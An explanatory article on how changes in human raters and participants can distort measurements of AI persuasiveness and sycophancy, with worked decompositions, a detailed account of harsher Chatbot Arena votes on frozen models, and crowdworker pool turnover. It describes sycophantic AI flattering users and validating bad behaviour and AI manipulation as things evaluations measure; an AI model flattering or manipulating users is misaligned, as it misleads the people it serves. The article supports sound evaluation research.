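# Drift in the human raters and participants used to judge AI persuasion and flattery

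## How a change in participants can look like a change in a model

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people believe, and they often agree with or compliment their users. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than accuracy or good advice warrants. AI companies, government institutes and university researchers measure persuasiveness and sycophancy because a persuasive model could spread false beliefs and a sycophantic one could assure someone who has behaved badly that they don't need to apologize.

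A program can count how often a model endorses what its user did, but measuring whether an argument persuades anyone is harder to automate. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had its models score arguments for persuasiveness, and the scores did not correlate well with human participants' judgments. Researchers therefore recruit people, but this year's participants may differ from last year's, or the same people may have changed. A new model's score can then differ from its predecessor's for reasons unrelated to the model.

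### Persuasion experiments and rating studies

In a persuasion experiment, a person states an attitude, meets a persuader, and states the attitude again. In Anthropic's very simple version, participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of roughly 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. Each argument's persuasiveness score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three people. The 56 claims were about topics on which Anthropic expected few people to have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration.

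A before-and-after difference combines the persuader's influence with anything else that might change the second answer, such as inattention or a wish to please the researcher. Many experiments therefore compare people who met the persuader with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used this design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, one with a human persuader, or a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposal again. The *persuasive effect* is the difference in final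 attitude or behaviour between the people who met the persuader and the control group, usually in percentage points (pp). In the study's first two experiments, it was about 14 pp for AI.

Google DeepMind's variant, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also began by measuring participants' beliefs on a 0–100 scale. The control group turned over cards that argued for one side of the question instead of having a neutral chat. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

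In a rating study, people judge the AI's answers, some of which may flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, both randomized, with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a quarrel in which most outside readers had blamed the narrator, then saw an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher on a scale from 1 to 7. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

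Those ratings are *absolute judgments*, meaning that each participant saw one AI and judged how good it was against their own standard. In a *relative judgment*, a participant sees two answers together and chooses the better one. The distinction matters for drift because a person's standard can change without changing how they rank two answers.

Many participants come from crowdwork platforms such as Prolific, where researchers post paid tasks and registered members choose which to take. Developers compare the resulting scores across model generations because a marked rise may mean that a new model needs stronger safeguards.

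Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a comparison of this sort. The company sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. One level covers harmful manipulation and is meant to help track models that people could misuse for it (Google DeepMind, 2026). The test of Gemini 3 Pro used 610 participants from Prolific. The model and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both outperformed a set of flashcards on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly, and the results did not come near the alert thresholds.

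The report's manipulation section gives no dates for the two models' tests. If researchers randomly assigned the old and new models to people from the same pool in the same period (a *concurrent comparison*), a change in the participants cannot explain the result. If the older model's figures came from an earlier round, "no difference" could also mean that the new model was stronger but its participants were harder to influence.

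### How a participant pool drifts

The *participant pool* is the set of people a study recruits from, such as the members of Prolific. *Pool drift* is any change over time in those people or their circumstances that would alter a score even if the model stayed the same.

The most obvious change is in who belongs to the participant pool. Platforms open in new countries, old members leave, and a burst of publicity can bring in thousands of people of one age or political leaning. Participants can also change with practice. Someone who has taken part in twenty persuasion experiments may have guessed what the researchers are testing, and may resist or cooperate as a result. Hackenburg and colleagues let most participants return for conversations on new issues. Partly for this reason, their statistical model includes the number of previous conversations each person had.

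Researchers can also cause drift by rewriting their instructions. Asking people whether an answer is "helpful" encourages a kinder view of flattery than asking whether it is "honest". Readers also grow familiar with AI text. A style that impressed them in 2023 may seem like padding in 2026, or they may have come to rely on it. And chatbots now write some participants' answers. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting throughout their experiments to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations.

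Pool drift can come from *composition change*, in which different people take part, or *within-person change*, in which the same people come to judge or respond differently. New membership is a composition change, while practice and growing familiarity cause within-person change. New instructions also count as within-person change because they make the same people answer differently. Chatbot-written answers can be either, since a long-standing member may start using a chatbot to do the work, or a program may have been answering for a new account from the beginning.

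Data that follow the same people over time can help distinguish a change in who is in the pool from a change in how its members judge. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point out that if only the pool's membership changes, no individual rater should become harsher. If people adapt to better AI, individual raters should become harsher, and each wave of newcomers should be harsher than the last, because they have met better AI before they arrive. This makes the distinction a little less clear, since newcomers change the pool's membership but may differ from earlier raters only through the same growing familiarity with AI that changes existing members. Chen and colleagues did find harsher verdicts over time on *frozen models*, meaning model versions that do not change, which is good reason to treat drift as a practical concern.

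### Splitting a change in score into its parts

How much a given person or group moves in response to a fixed persuasive message is their *persuadability*. Since groups differ in it, the effect that an experiment measures is a weighted average:

measured effect at time *t* = sum over groups of (share of the group at *t*) × (effect of the model on that group at *t*)

Now take an old model tested at an earlier date and a new model tested at a later one. The change in the score is the sum of three parts:

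- **Model part:** sum over groups of (later share) × (new model's effect at the later date − old model's effect at the later date)
- **Within-group part:** sum over groups of (later share) × (old model's effect at the later date − old model's effect at the earlier date)
- **Composition part:** sum over groups of (later share − earlier share) × (old model's effect at the earlier date)

The old model's effect at the later date is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels from the total. Testing the old model at the earlier date and the new model at the later date therefore gives the total, but it can't separate the model part from the within-group part. Separating them requires measuring the missing effect by rerunning the old model in the later pool.

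The composition part can become large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pool contains only occasional and daily AI users, and an old model moves occasional users by 12 pp and daily users by 6 pp. A new model is 25% stronger in both groups, so it moves them by 15 pp and 7.5 pp. The mix of the two groups changes, but each person's persuadability stays the same.

| Invented case | Pool: occasional / daily users | Calculation | Score |
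|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% / 30% | 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 | 10.2 pp |
| Old model | 30% / 70% | 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 | 7.8 pp |
| New model | 70% / 30% | 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 7.5 | 12.75 pp |
| New model | 30% / 70% | 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 7.5 | 9.75 pp |

Suppose the developer tested the old model when occasional users made up 70% of the pool and the new one when they made up 30%. The published scores would be 10.2 and 9.75, so the new model would look slightly weaker, although it is a quarter stronger with every person in the pool. This is *masking*, where pool drift hides a real change in models. In the split, the model part is +1.95 pp, the composition part is −2.4 pp, and the within-group part is zero, for a total of −0.45 pp.

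If the pool moves the other way, from 30% occasional users to 70%, the old model goes from 7.8 to 10.2, an apparent gain of about 31% even though the model hasn't changed. This is *mimicking*, in which pool drift looks like a change in the model. The false gain is larger than the real 25% improvement concealed in the masking case.

With only two groups, the composition part is the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' effects. Here, a swing of 40 points times a gap of 6 pp gives 2.4 pp. Composition matters much only when both factors are large. If the old model had moved the two groups by 10 and 8 pp, the same swing would have shifted its score by only 0.8 pp, and the new model would still have scored higher, at 10.75 against 9.4.

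The size of these gaps depends on which trait changes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of their participants altered AI's advantage over human persuaders. Across the subgroups in which the advantage was statistically significant, it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp. After correction for the number of tests, only two characteristics clearly mattered, people's starting attitude and their knowledge of the issue. The advantage was 7.0 pp among people with low knowledge and 5.4 pp among people with high knowledge, so moving 40% of the pool from one group to the other would change the average by about 0.6 pp. These figures compare AI with humans rather than with a neutral chat, so they are only a rough guide to the gaps that the formula needs. They do suggest that a pool can change in many respects without much effect on the results. A change in nationality may have a larger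 effect, since Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India often changed their beliefs and acted on them at different rates from people in Britain and the United States.

The example assumes that daily users are persuaded less, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warm and personally tailored chatbots, frequent AI users trusted the AI more, which could make them easier to persuade. People with greater AI literacy had less trust in the AI's competence, but literacy was not associated with the experiment's measure of persuasion. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) tested a chatbot that helped people pursue personal goals, which is not persuasion in the present sense, and found no significant sign that its benefit depended on how often people had used generative AI. That analysis was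 exploratory, and a non-significant result does not show that the groups respond alike. If they did, adding more daily users to the pool would not change the score. If daily users were easier to persuade, the shift toward them in the example would inflate the new model's score instead of hiding its strength.

The same error can occur with no change in membership if the participants themselves change. Suppose the invented pool stays at 70% occasional users, but everyone becomes a fifth harder to persuade between the two tests. The new model's effects fall from 15 and 7.5 pp to 12 and 6 pp, which are exactly the old model's earlier effects. It therefore scores 10.2 pp, as the old model did, and the comparison would not show a real gain of 25%. Checking the pool's make-up would not reveal the problem.

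The within-group part of the split doesn't measure only within-person change, because it also includes any change in membership that the chosen groups don't capture. If the researcher groups people by AI use but the pool has become more knowledgeable about politics, the effect of that composition change will appear in the within-group part. The sizes of the parts also depend on which date supplies the weights. In the masking example, weighting the model part by the earlier pool gives +2.55 pp for the model and −3.0 pp for composition. The total is −0.45 pp either way, but the amount due to the model has no single value when the model's improvement differs between groups.

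### What a control group removes

Researchers use a control group to isolate the persuader's influence, and it corrects for some changes in participants but not all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants in the first year start at an average agreement of 50, that the control group ends at 51, and that people who talked to the AI end at 61.2. The persuasive effect is 10.2 pp. By the second year the news has shifted opinion, and everybody starts 10 points higher. The control group ends at 61 and the AI group at 71.2, so the effect is still 10.2 pp. Random assignment gives both groups the same mixture of people at the same moment, so anything that raises or lowers everyone's answers equally cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other.

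A fall in persuadability does not cancel out when the control group's result is subtracted from the AI group's. If people in the second year are a fifth harder to persuade, the control group still ends at 61, because its members discussed something neutral and nobody tried to persuade them. The AI group ends at about 69.2, so the effect shrinks to 8.2 pp, and the control group's answers don't show why. Because participants were randomised, 8.2 pp is a correct estimate of this model's effect on these people. The error comes only from comparing it with last year's 10.2 pp and attributing the difference to the models.

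A control group does not always cancel out drift in participants' starting attitudes. On a scale that ends at 100, a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th, and they suggest that this limit may explain part of the difference. Their main statistical model adjusts for each person's starting attitude, but it estimates one average effect for each type of persuader, and that average still depends on where the participants started. If the pool drifts towards agreement with the test's proposals, a persuader can therefore look weaker.

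As a control condition, Anthropic had participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that their opinions barely changed. This is a sensible check for random noise and careless answering, but it could not detect a change in how persuadable participants are, because even highly persuadable people will go on believing that water freezes at 0°C.

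Flashcards with real arguments on them are more informative, since the control group then faces some persuasion too. If the cards change the minds of 20% of readers and the AI changes the minds of 40%, and a year later both figures have fallen by a fifth, to 16% and 32%, the plain difference drops from 20 points to 16. Google DeepMind instead reports an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a changed mind in the AI group by the odds in the card group, and this would fall only from about 2.7 to 2.5. A persuasive control can therefore offset much of a general rise in resistance to persuasion, but not a suspicion of AI alone, which the card readers would have no reason to feel. Using a persuasive control also makes the result depend on the cards. Akbulut and colleagues observed that their health cards, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually effective, and that this may partly explain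 why the AI's measured effect on health choices was low.

The same reasoning applies to rating studies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the non-sycophantic AI serves as the control. If every rater became half a point stricter, both averages would fall and the gap between them would stay the same. A developer who tracks only one model's average rating from year to year has no control and would record a decline. But the gap also depends on how much people enjoy being told that they are right. If raters learn to notice flattery and mark it down, the sycophantic AI's advantage will shrink even if both AIs give the same answers as before.

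## Chatbot Arena: harsher votes on unchanged models, 2023 to 2024

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare large language models for free. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform, which had collected more than 240,000 votes by then.

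LMSYS, a research organization, ran Chatbot Arena to rank models. It happened to keep some of them on the site unchanged for more than a year, and the public voted on them throughout. Chen and colleagues used LMSYS's public log of these votes to look for pool drift. Their analysis starts on 1 May 2023, two days after the "both are bad" button appeared, and the log ends on 14 August 2024.

Of the 129 models in the log, 106 were counted as frozen: 33 dated releases that their makers publish as fixed versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with a single published set of weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. The other 23 names were excluded because they could point to a changing model, as gemini-pro could. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

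Visitors didn't know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation couldn't affect their votes. Software chose each pair of models, so visitors couldn't seek out models they disliked. But they wrote their own prompts, and the log doesn't contain the text of the prompts or the answers.

### When neither answer is good enough

Voters make a relative judgment when they choose the left or right answer and an absolute one when they press "both are bad". Chen and colleagues connect the two in a simple model of a vote, where *q*(A) and *q*(B) are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept.

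- If the higher of *q*(A) and *q*(B) is below *r*, the voter presses "both are bad".
- Otherwise, the voter chooses the better answer.

Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. With a standard of 5.5, they choose the first answer. If their standard rises to 6.5, they reject both, although they still think the first is better. This model of voting has no rule for ties, which made up 19% of the votes on frozen pairs, but the share of ties hardly changed over the period.

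Under this model, "both are bad" votes on unchanged models can become more common for three reasons. Voters may raise their standard. They may read more closely and notice flaws they would once have missed, which lowers *q*. Or the answers may be worse, perhaps because people ask harder questions or because a company runs the same model with different settings. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases, since the votes don't show whether voters raised their standard or read more closely. They suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two.

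*Adaptation-level theory*, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, holds that people judge a thing against a reference level that combines their past experiences of similar things. Someone who has spent a year using better chatbots would therefore have higher standards and be less impressed by a 2023 model. Choosing between two answers on the screen doesn't require a remembered reference, so that choice should change much less. But standards don't always rise. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

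Research on synthetic speech found a similar split using recordings that really were identical. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) asked 304 listeners to rate speech from 187 sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the speech came from contests held between 2008 and 2020. Within each contest, the old and new average scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, so the systems kept roughly the same order. But the scores typically differed by 0.23 to 0.77 points, depending on the contest.

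Those gaps could have causes other than the passage of time. The new listeners were Japanese speakers rating English, and they heard systems from many contests mixed together. According to *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), a system's rating can drop by up to about one point on a five-point scale when listeners hear it among a narrower set of better systems. An absolute rating can therefore fall without any long-term change in the listeners, which is a reason to examine what else changed on Chatbot Arena.

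### More rejections, but a level ranking in 2024

Chen and colleagues estimated the trend with a regression that, in its simplest form, is:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = usual level for this pair + *β* × months since 1 May 2023 + error

The usual level is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each pair of models. It accounts for everything about the two models that stays the same, including their quality, so *β* reflects only how votes on the same pair changed over time.

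The estimate of *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. Its standard error was 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1. The standard error allows for votes in the same week sharing the same news and website version. Ignoring this would have more than halved it.

A simpler comparison gives a similar answer. Fourteen pairs of frozen models each had at least fifty votes between May and October 2023 and at least fifty more between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the average went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the average rose by about 1.5 pp a month. One pair was gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, which were among the strongest models of 2023, so the rise wasn't confined to models that had always been poor.

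The trend over the whole fifteen months is less certain than you would expect from the number of votes. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that the site tested over only 2.1 months, so the long trend is pieced together from many short ones. Chen and colleagues convert the slope to about 21 pp a year. Their separate monthly estimates show the share for the same pairs rising 17.8 pp from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 14 pp a year. The slope mostly reflects 2024, when the share rose faster.

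Relative judgments changed much less. Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model in each pair by its *Bradley–Terry rating*, a single number based on a model's wins and losses against all its opponents. Among *decisive votes*, in which the voter chose one of the answers, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time. In 2024, this share had a trend of 0.00 pp a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 pp for its total change that year. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 pp.

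The evidence for a stable ranking applies only to 2024, because relative judgments moved in 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 pp below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 pp below that level. Voters cast only about 105,000 of the votes on frozen pairs in 2023, and the early ones concerned a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. It could also have happened because voters became less attentive or some of the stronger models got worse.

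A rising standard could change the stronger model's share of decisive votes without anyone changing their preferences. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of decisive votes on easy prompts and 80% on hard ones. If voters become so strict that they reject both answers to every hard prompt, only the easy prompts still produce decisive votes, and the stronger model's share falls to 60%. The flat result for 2024 is therefore an empirical finding, because the threshold model doesn't guarantee a level ranking.

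Drift in absolute judgments can also affect a ranking through the scoring rules. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose 64% of the votes on a pair of models are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them. Its score is 0.64 × 0.667 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 60.7%. If 14% of all votes then move from decisive to "both are bad", its score falls to 58.3%, even though voters who choose a winner still pick the stronger model two-thirds of the time. A researcher who wants a purely relative measure should leave out the "both are bad" votes.

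Relative scores also depend on which models are compared. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in the same log that votes between related models were more one-sided than their ratings implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. Similar answers may differ in just a few details, which makes it easier to agree on the better one. A new model's win rate against its predecessor is therefore not equivalent to one estimated from their results against other companies' models. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a study of drift still has to compare the same pairs over time, as Chen and colleagues did.

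The drift did not show in the site-wide raw votes. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Someone who watched only the "both are bad" share would have concluded that the models hadn't improved, because the harsher voting masked their progress. The drift could also mimic a decline in a single frozen model, since its rejections rose and someone following it might have concluded that it had got worse.

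### Returning voters and newcomers

Chen and colleagues followed returning voters to separate changes in individuals' voting from changes in who was voting. The log gives each voter a scrambled identifier, and 24,508 identifiers appeared over a period of at least a month. They were 6% of all identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. Chen and colleagues compared each identifier's later votes with its earlier ones and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month.

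A narrower comparison used only votes by the same identifier on the same pair of models more than a month apart. Across these 11,642 votes, the rise was 2.30 percentage points a month. The 95% interval is wide (about 1.0 to 3.6 points), so this doesn't show that the change was faster than in the broader comparison. The result does rule out the possibility that returning voters seemed harsher only because they were seeing different models.

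Newcomers also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues looked at only the first recorded vote from each identifier and found that "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later the voter arrived. Practice on the site can't easily explain this, since these people had no earlier recorded votes. Later arrivals may already have been used to better chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been a different sort of people.

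Practice seems to account for part of the change among returning voters. Controlling for the number of earlier votes reduced their trend from 1.90 to 1.50 pp a month. Within the same month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 pp more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from identifiers with fewer. But this comparison is between different people, and frequent voters may have been more demanding from the start.

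The main weakness of this evidence is that LMSYS made the identifiers from network addresses. Many people at a university or office may share one address, and one person may use several. If a class of enthusiastic students votes from a university in January and a more sceptical group votes from there in June, they appear in the log as a single voter who has become harsher. In the extreme case where the people behind each address changed at random, the trend within an address would match the trend for the whole site. The actual figures are close, at 1.90 and 1.71 pp. Real change within people would produce the same pattern, and it's hard to believe that most addresses changed hands so quickly, but proving that individuals changed would require a panel of known people.

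Chen and colleagues also tested whether voters became harsher right after seeing a strong model, and found no such effect. The site chose the models in each vote, so the test works almost like an experiment. In the version comparing each identifier with itself, votes were slightly milder after a stronger model, by 0.25 percentage points per 100 rating points.

This fits a reference level that builds up slowly over many experiences, as in adaptation-level theory, but it isn't direct evidence for one. The log doesn't record which other AI systems people had used. The average rating of the models on the site also rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over those months. News coverage of AI errors, for example, could have made people more critical.

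### Checks on prompts, model settings and the website

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation, because people who learn what chatbots can do may ask more of them. The log lacks the prompts but records their language and length, whether they involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. A single language model assigned the labels afterwards, so their meaning didn't change during the period. Controlling for prompt content and conversation length reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 pp a month.

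These features explained just 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so features missing from the log could explain much more. Chen and colleagues calculated that if unrecorded features had distorted the trend as strongly as the recorded ones, all prompt features together would need to explain about 23% of the variation to remove the trend completely. If they explained 10%, the trend would still be about 1 pp a month. Harder prompts could therefore account for a substantial part of the rise but probably not all of it. The best check would be to follow identical prompts, but with this log that can only be done roughly, using prompts marked as very common. The estimate for those prompts was 1.61 pp a month, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

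A frozen model can also produce different answers if a company changes the instructions it adds to every prompt or the maximum answer length. There is some reason to suspect this, because Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month and Claude 3 Opus's shrank by 3.2%, even after allowing for the opponent and prompt length. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked had stable answer lengths. When two of those eight were paired, the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 percentage points a month.

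That is lower than the main estimate, but the groups of votes also differed in their average level of rejection. The last column of the table below shows the monthly rise divided by each group's average.

| Votes included | Rise per month | Average "both are bad" share | Rise ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 pp | 17.1% | 10.0% |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 pp | 14.7% | 8.8% |
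| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | 1.41 pp | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 pp | 23.2% | 9.1% |
| Models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 pp | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Pairs observed for at least three months | 1.54 pp | 14.5% | 10.6% |
| Pairs observed for at least six months | 1.10 pp | 12.4% | 8.9% |

In percentage points, the largest trend is almost twice the smallest, but as a proportion of the average, all the trends are between about 9% and 11%. The pairs observed longest are especially useful because they depend least on joining short trends together. Their rise is smaller, but most of the difference disappears after adjusting for their lower rejection rate, so it is weak evidence that the main estimate is too high. However, these pairs make up less than 3% of the votes and mostly involve open models from 2023.

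Changes to the website are harder to rule out as an explanation. The site's public code shows 56 changes to the voting page during the period, 11 of them major. Chen and colleagues measured the trend only within the periods between changes, to exclude sudden jumps caused by a new page layout. The trend was 2.61 pp a month when they split the data at major changes only, and 1.03 pp a month when they split it at all changes. The jumps at major changes were no larger on average than those on comparison dates without a major change. The change dates come from the code, and some changes may have gone live later.

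Two larger jumps coincided with the arrival of new models. "Both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 5.0 pp in mid-May 2024, when GPT-4o appeared on the site, and by 8.7 pp on 7 August 2024, when daily traffic also increased from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes. People's standards are unlikely to change that much overnight, so a sudden influx of different visitors or an unrecorded change to the site would better explain at least the August jump. Leaving out that final week lowers the main trend only to 1.56 pp a month, so the trend doesn't depend on the August jump, although the jump does inflate the estimate of the total change by the end.

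Together, the checks make it very likely that people judged the same models more harshly over time, and fairly likely that much of this came from individual people becoming harsher. The exact rate is less certain, so 1 to 2 percentage points a month is a fairer summary than 1.71.

### Removing the drift with votes on other models

A developer may not need to know why votes became harsher, only whether its own model changed. Chen and colleagues tested a correction for this purpose on the eighteen frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. They took one model at a time and did the following:

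1. They set aside every vote that involved the chosen model.
2. Using the remaining frozen pairs, they estimated how much higher or lower the "both are bad" share was in each month for the same pairs.
3. They subtracted these monthly differences from the votes on the chosen model's own pairs.
4. They measured whatever trend was left.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises from 14% in January to 21% in June. If the share also rises by 6 percentage points on pairs without that model, the corrected June figure is 15%, and only 1 percentage point of the rise is specific to that model.

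Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models showed a significant rise, and the average trend was 1.40 pp a month. Afterwards, the average was 0.19 pp a month, with three models still rising significantly and one falling significantly. The correction removed about 86% of the average trend without using the chosen model's votes to estimate the drift, which is good evidence that most of the drift was common to all the models.

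The correction doesn't show that the voters caused the drift. If everyone had started asking harder questions, votes on all the models would have become harsher together, and the correction would have removed that too. This makes it more useful in practice, since developers can apply it without knowing the cause. But they shouldn't use it when people's needs have grown, because a model that no longer meets those needs has a real problem, even if it is as good as before. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures.

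The correction depends on the drift being similar for the reference models and the model under test. The drift was similar for general quality, but it might not be for flattery. People who learn to dislike compliments would mark down a flattering model more than a blunt one, so subtracting the blunt model's drift would remove only part of the flattering model's drift.

Persuasion is even further from what Chatbot Arena measures. Voters judge which answer is better, and they can think an answer is poor but still change their opinion because of it. The rise in "both are bad" votes therefore doesn't show how much persuadability changed, or even whether it went up or down.

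### Later Chatbot Arena votes

Later figures from the site seem at first to show the opposite trend. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena, the company that now runs the site, reports that "both are bad" once made up 17–20% of votes in which both models were among the top 25. That was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and later to about 9%. Ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 35.7% of all votes in the 2023–2024 log, but *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports a share of 27.5% among 135,634 votes from April to July 2025.

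These figures are compatible with the earlier drift because the models in them kept changing. In the threshold model, rejections fall whenever answers improve faster than the voters' standard rises, so the standard could still have been rising while rejections fell. In 2023–2024, large improvements left the overall rejection rate almost unchanged, but the figures show that this balance didn't last. Gostev thinks that expectations and prompts both shifted. For expert questions in mathematics and physics, rejections were very high around the end of 2024 before falling steeply, and he attributes the rises in these figures to changing expectations rather than worse models.

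Researchers also cannot simply add the later votes to the earlier ones. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site launched a new interface on 27 May 2025 that lets people continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then receive the winning answer from the previous round as context. About 70% of votes on the new interface were the first in a conversation, and including the others lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. The share of difficult and coding prompts had also grown. LMArena switched to a different language model to label prompts, which explains most of an apparent fall in prompts that test whether a model follows instructions.

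LMArena keeps its leaderboard comparable over time by fixing the score of one old model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1,114 and measuring the others relative to it. This method can't show whether voters have become harder to please, because only the differences between models affect the scores.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign people to use stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks, then ask everyone to judge the same saved pairs of answers. Each person would choose the better answer in each pair, say whether each answer was acceptable, and repeat both judgments after a delay. If the people who had used stronger AI rejected more of the saved answers, exposure to better models would be the cause, because the prompts, answers and interface would be the same for everyone.

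## Mechanical Turk and Prolific: changing membership and practised participants

Chatbot Arena's voters were anonymous, so Chen and colleagues could only infer whether the same people were coming back. Paid platforms register their members, and researchers have surveyed them for more than a decade. These surveys show how quickly a study's participants can change and how much experience they already have.

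### Turnover on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, is an online marketplace for small paid tasks where many academics recruit participants. Amazon doesn't publish MTurk workers' demographics, so Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis surveyed them for *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018). From March 2015 to July 2017 they posted a half-minute survey every 15 minutes, paying five cents per response, and 39,461 people responded. About 75% were in the United States and 16% in India, but Indian workers were more likely to take the survey, so their true share was lower.

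Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of any group of workers would leave the platform within 12 to 18 months. If people leave at a steady rate, only 25–40% of those present for one test would still be there for a second test two years later. Newcomers arrived about as fast as others left, so the total number of workers stayed roughly constant despite this turnover.

Turnover changes a score only if the newcomers differ from the people they replace. They did in May 2016, when the American share of Mechanical Turk workers dropped sharply as people joined from Canada, Britain and elsewhere. Difallah and colleagues believe Amazon had lifted a 2012 restriction on sign-ups from abroad. The mix of countries then slowly moved back towards what it had been. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* describes an earlier shift, from mostly American workers on moderate incomes towards an international group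 that included many young, well-educated Indians.

The mix also changed within a single day, with Americans making up about 45% of the workers at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight. Two tests launched on the same day could therefore reach quite different people, unless the researcher admitted workers from only one country or ran both tests around the clock.

### The 2020 pandemic

On 16 March 2020 the US government introduced strict social distancing, and millions of Americans had to look for ways to earn money from home. In *Turking in the time of COVID*, Arechar and Rand (2021) used 15,539 responses from 23 studies to examine how this changed MTurk samples. After the restrictions began, participants were somewhat less likely to be white, Democrats or experienced MTurk workers, which made the samples more like the American population. They also did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test,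 a short set of questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. Most of the differences came from new members, who were more diverse than existing members but less attentive.

CloudResearch, a company that helps academics run studies on MTurk, reported that the platform's demographics stayed stable during the pandemic. It suggested that existing members who had lost other work might have done more tasks, though it also saw signs of greater diversity among new members. For a persuasion study, the disagreement about demographics may be less important than the fall in attention, which demographic data wouldn't reveal.

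Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021), in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested whether the results of 12 published experiments still held in this period. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a week for 13 weeks between March and July 2020 through Lucid, another marketplace for survey respondents. They repeated some of the experiments several times, for a total of 33 replications. Ten of the 12 experiments replicated, one did so partially, and one failed.

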